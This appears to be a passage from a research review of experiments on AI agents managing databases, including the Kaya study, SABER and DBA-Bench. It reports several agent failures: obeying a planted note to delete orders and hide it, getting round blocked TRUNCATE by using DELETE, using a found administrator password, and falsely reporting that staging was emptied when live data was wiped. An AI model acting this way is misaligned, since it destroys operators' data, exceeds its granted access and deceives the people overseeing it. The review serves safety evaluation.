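Valkey numbers its databases, and every new connection starts in database 0. Kaya and colleagues stored the live data there and told the agents so. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear staging sent FLUSHDB, which empties the current database, without first switching to database 1. In another 15, it sent FLUSHALL, which empties every database. With the least-privilege account, which could run neither command, the loss of original rows fell from 11.1% to zero.

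The layout inflated the original figure, which would have been about 6% without the 23 FLUSHDB trials. On the SQL systems, sessions did not open inside the live data, so the same slip would have failed. No agent on the other eight systems permanently lost protected rows in the staging tasks. The scripted mistake that no preventive control could stop was therefore rare in practice, at least with these models and obviously named copies.

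On PostgreSQL, the agents destroyed original rows mostly with statements that the least-privilege account still allowed. With the quickstart login, the planted support note caused 11 of the 21 losses by leading the agents to delete orders, and the disk-space task caused nine. With the least-privilege account, the note again caused 11 losses and the disk-space task caused ten.

The disk-space trials show that an agent blocked from one operation can get the same result with a weaker permission. When PostgreSQL blocked the agent from truncating or dropping a table, the agent then used DELETE to remove rows from it in 6 of 36 trials. On MySQL it did so in 8 of 36. An operator who withholds TRUNCATE but grants DELETE therefore still lets the agent empty a table, though more slowly.

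These results are weaker evidence about least privilege in general than the control's name suggests. The tested account could delete rows in every application table, because the vendors' standard recipes allow it. An agent that summarises support notes doesn't need that right, and its DELETE would have failed under a role like `shop_reports`. The Kafka account was closer to such a role, since it could not delete messages or the streams that hold them, and no original rows were lost there. Chance played a small part in the absence of losses, because two of the 14 Kafka losses under the quickstart login had another cause that the restricted account would have allowed.

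Some agents with restricted accounts also found an administrator's password in the data and used it.

Restricting the account prevented little useful work on the systems the models could operate. On PostgreSQL, the models completed 93.8% of the harmless tasks with the quickstart login and 94.4% with least privilege. The largest drop was 9 percentage points, on Cassandra.

Cassandra's good result comes from recovery rather than prevention. With the quickstart login, agents destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of trials, slightly more often than on PostgreSQL, but automatic snapshots could undo all of these losses. On ClickHouse, where tables can be restored for a few minutes after they are dropped, recovery reduced the rate of loss from 15.7% to 3.9%. Kaya and colleagues ran these recoveries seconds after the mistake, well within ClickHouse's time limit.

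Another 2,916 trials on three related systems gave similar results. Least privilege did not reduce the loss of original rows on MariaDB (8.3% before, 9.0% after) or on the search engine Elasticsearch (3.2% before and after). On Redis, which Valkey was forked from, least privilege cut the loss from 12.5% to 0.2%.

### Agents that read the planted note

The planted note told "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order before doing anything else, and not to mention it. Agents obeyed it in 13.2% of all trials of that task. This figure overstates the agents' resistance, because many never managed to read the note. On Kafka, no agent saw it in any of the 72 trials.

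Among agents that did read it, the rates on the four SQL systems were much higher:

| System | Read the note | Deleted the orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| PostgreSQL | 51 | 22 | 43% |
| MySQL | 52 | 20 | 38% |
| ClickHouse | 55 | 19 | 35% |

As with DataInterpreter, a model can have a low overall attack success rate because it is bad at the task rather than because it resists attacks. If the shop's operator switched to a model that found the notes more reliably but was just as easily misled by them, more attacks would succeed.

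A denylist would probably have let the deletion through, since `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'` resembles routine housekeeping.

### Missing and misleading reports

An operator might start investigating damage by reading the agent's report. The main models caused some damage in 739 trials, and the scoring program first judged the report missing or misleading in 172 of them. Kaya and colleagues then read the 49 written reports from those 172 trials and found that 23 were accurate. That leaves 149 trials, or 20.2% of those with damage, without a usable account of what happened.

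In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. In the other 26, the report missed or denied a change. For example, several agents on Valkey emptied the live database and reported that they had emptied staging. The true share may be higher than 20.2%, since nobody reread the reports that passed the automatic check.

Most of the reports mentioned the damage, and a higher turn limit would probably have produced more reports. But operators cannot tell a false report from a true one by reading it, so they still have to compare the tables.

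### Choosing a safer model or a safer database

Kaya and colleagues expected attempts at damage to vary more between database systems than between models, and by their registered measure they did. The share of trials with a destructive statement ranged from 36% to 62% across systems and from 50% to 56% across models. However, the measure counted every deletion or update, even those the user had asked for, and missed some harmful commands on the less familiar systems. Permanent losses varied almost as much between models as between systems. With the quickstart login, they ranged from 0 to 15.5% across systems and from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

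Granite-4.1-8B had the fewest losses, but it was not clearly the most careful model. It lost original rows in 1.5% of trials, compared with 8.1% for Gemma-4-12B. But it also completed only 68% of the harmless tasks on MySQL, while the other three main models each completed 97%. Its low loss rate may partly reflect failure to carry out harmful plans rather than caution.

Models that failed most tasks could still destroy data, though. On Valkey, the models completed about a quarter of the harmless tasks and still had the highest loss of original rows with the quickstart login. An agent can send FLUSHALL, which deletes every key, without the knowledge of the data that it needs to change one order correctly.

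Larger models did not do better within the narrow range tested. In a smaller set of trials with the quickstart login, a model with 4 billion parameters caused permanent losses in 12.0% of trials, one with 9 billion in 10.8%, and one with 35 billion in 12.7%. The largest uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so this comparison is weak evidence about frontier models.

No agent wrote to the database in 612 trials in which a user announced a code freeze and asked only how many orders customers had cancelled. Unlike the Replit agent that broke its freeze, these agents had a simple question to answer and nothing to repair.

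### How much weight the study can bear

The study is less precise than its number of trials suggests, because the 432 trials of each system amount to about a dozen independent observations. Repeating the same request with the same model gave the same result for permanent loss in 94% to 96% of cases, and the three wordings of a task produced almost the same results.

Valkey shows the effect of this on the statistics. Least privilege reduced the loss of original rows in six tasks and increased it in none, and the other six tasks had no such losses. If the account type made no difference, the probability of six changes all in one direction would be

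2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

After correction for testing eight systems, the p-value rises to 0.25, far above the usual limit of 0.05. An account without the right to flush a database cannot flush it, whatever the test result, but it is uncertain how often agents in a real shop would try.

The scoring can also miss small losses. If an agent deletes five unrelated orders, the chance that none of them is protected is about 0.98⁵, or 90%. In the task where negative totals broke the revenue report, Kaya and colleagues found 19 trials in which the agent deleted live orders but no protected rows.

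Several of the most informative results come from analyses the researchers added after they knew the first results. These include the separate count of original rows, the injection rates among agents that read the note, and the recoveries on Cassandra and ClickHouse. Adding analyses at that stage can let researchers pick a flattering measure, but the count of original rows seems unlikely to have been chosen for that reason, because it removed much of the apparent benefit of least privilege. Three of the seven registered hypotheses met their criteria, two of them largely because of how the researchers had built the test.

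Kaya and colleagues develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. Their tool relies on the database's read-only mode, so they stood to benefit if permissions clearly outperformed denylists, but they did not find that. They disclosed this interest in advance and published every trial record. They planned a human check of the scoring program but did not document it well enough to report.

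The other results come from one simple agent program and six small, compressed models. Kaya and colleagues did not test commercial agents, human approval or review by a second model. They planned a measure of leaked data but never built it, so the results cover only lost and altered data. They also did not test safety training, so the study cannot show whether a trained model with broad permissions is safer than an untrained one with narrow permissions.

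### Tests of stronger models

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 716 coding tasks. Each task ran in an isolated project with real files, settings and sometimes a database. A program checked for harmful commands on a list and for harmful changes to the project. A language model could add violations that the program had missed but could not remove those it had found.

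The main score leaves out runs in which the model caused no harm only because it failed or refused without good reason:

harm rate = harmful runs / (all runs − incapable runs).

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest harm rate, 54.7%, and GPT-5.4 had 63.9%. The harm rate excludes runs in the incapable group, which made up 14.5% of Opus's runs. Across all its runs, Opus did something harmful in about 47%, finished the task safely in 31.0%, and refused for a good reason in 7.7%.

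| Source of the danger | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in files or tool results | 289 | 43.7% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| A risky shortcut, with no attacker | 186 | 60.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| A warning in the project that the model had to notice | 241 | 63.1% | 66.5% | 82.5% |

The middle row is closest to the recorded database losses. The user's request was legitimate and a safe method was available, but the model might still choose a harmful one, such as resetting a whole database when a small schema change would do. Removing the attacker barely lowered the average harm rate. The last row covers operations that are normal in development but dangerous in production. A file in the project identified the environment, but models often ran the operations even when it was production.

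A model that did well on other safety tests could still cause harm. Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of zero on two established tests of prompt injection, yet planted instructions in project files led to harm in 43.7% of its counted runs. More capable models were not always safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed at fewer tasks than the older DeepSeek-V3 but had a higher harm rate (79.6% against 72.4%). In the Qwen3.5 family, increasing model size from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters lowered the harm rate only from 78.6% to 73.4%.

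Hu and colleagues also repeated 100 tasks with three different agent programs. The average harm rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%, which is some evidence that such results don't depend on one program.

These rates are not comparable with the 4.9% on PostgreSQL because every SABER task contains a trap, and SABER counts leaked information and overly generous file permissions as violations, as well as lost data. Newer models have also replaced the ones SABER tested. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, although OpenAI designed those tests and they are probably easier. SABER does show that a model far more capable than the ones in the shop experiment can still often choose harmful commands on tasks that contain a trap.

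*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested database repair using 106 faults created in running PostgreSQL systems with active users. For each fault, an agent had to find the cause and fix it without breaking safety rules. Six systems based on general models and two specialised database agents running on GPT-5.5 each attempted every fault once, for a total of 848 runs.

| Result | Share of automated runs |
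|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 32.7% |
| Fault repaired | 19.6% |
| Passed with the safety rules respected | 12.4% |

The best automated system passed safely in 17.9% of cases, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators. Most of the failures were repairs that did not work, so the failure rate is not a rate of damage. If a safe pass means a successful repair that broke no rule, then more than a third of the successful repairs did break one. An operator who checked only whether the fault was gone would have accepted those too. The agents' safe pass rate was 19.6% on easy faults and 7.6% on harder ones.

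*DiagDBench*, published in November 2026, contains 6,940 artificial faults for training agents and 454 more, labelled by experts, for testing them. Several database agents had persistent difficulties with the test set. A training set this large could help fill a gap in the shop experiment by letting a developer train one copy of a model to repair databases carefully and compare it with an untrained copy under the same permissions.
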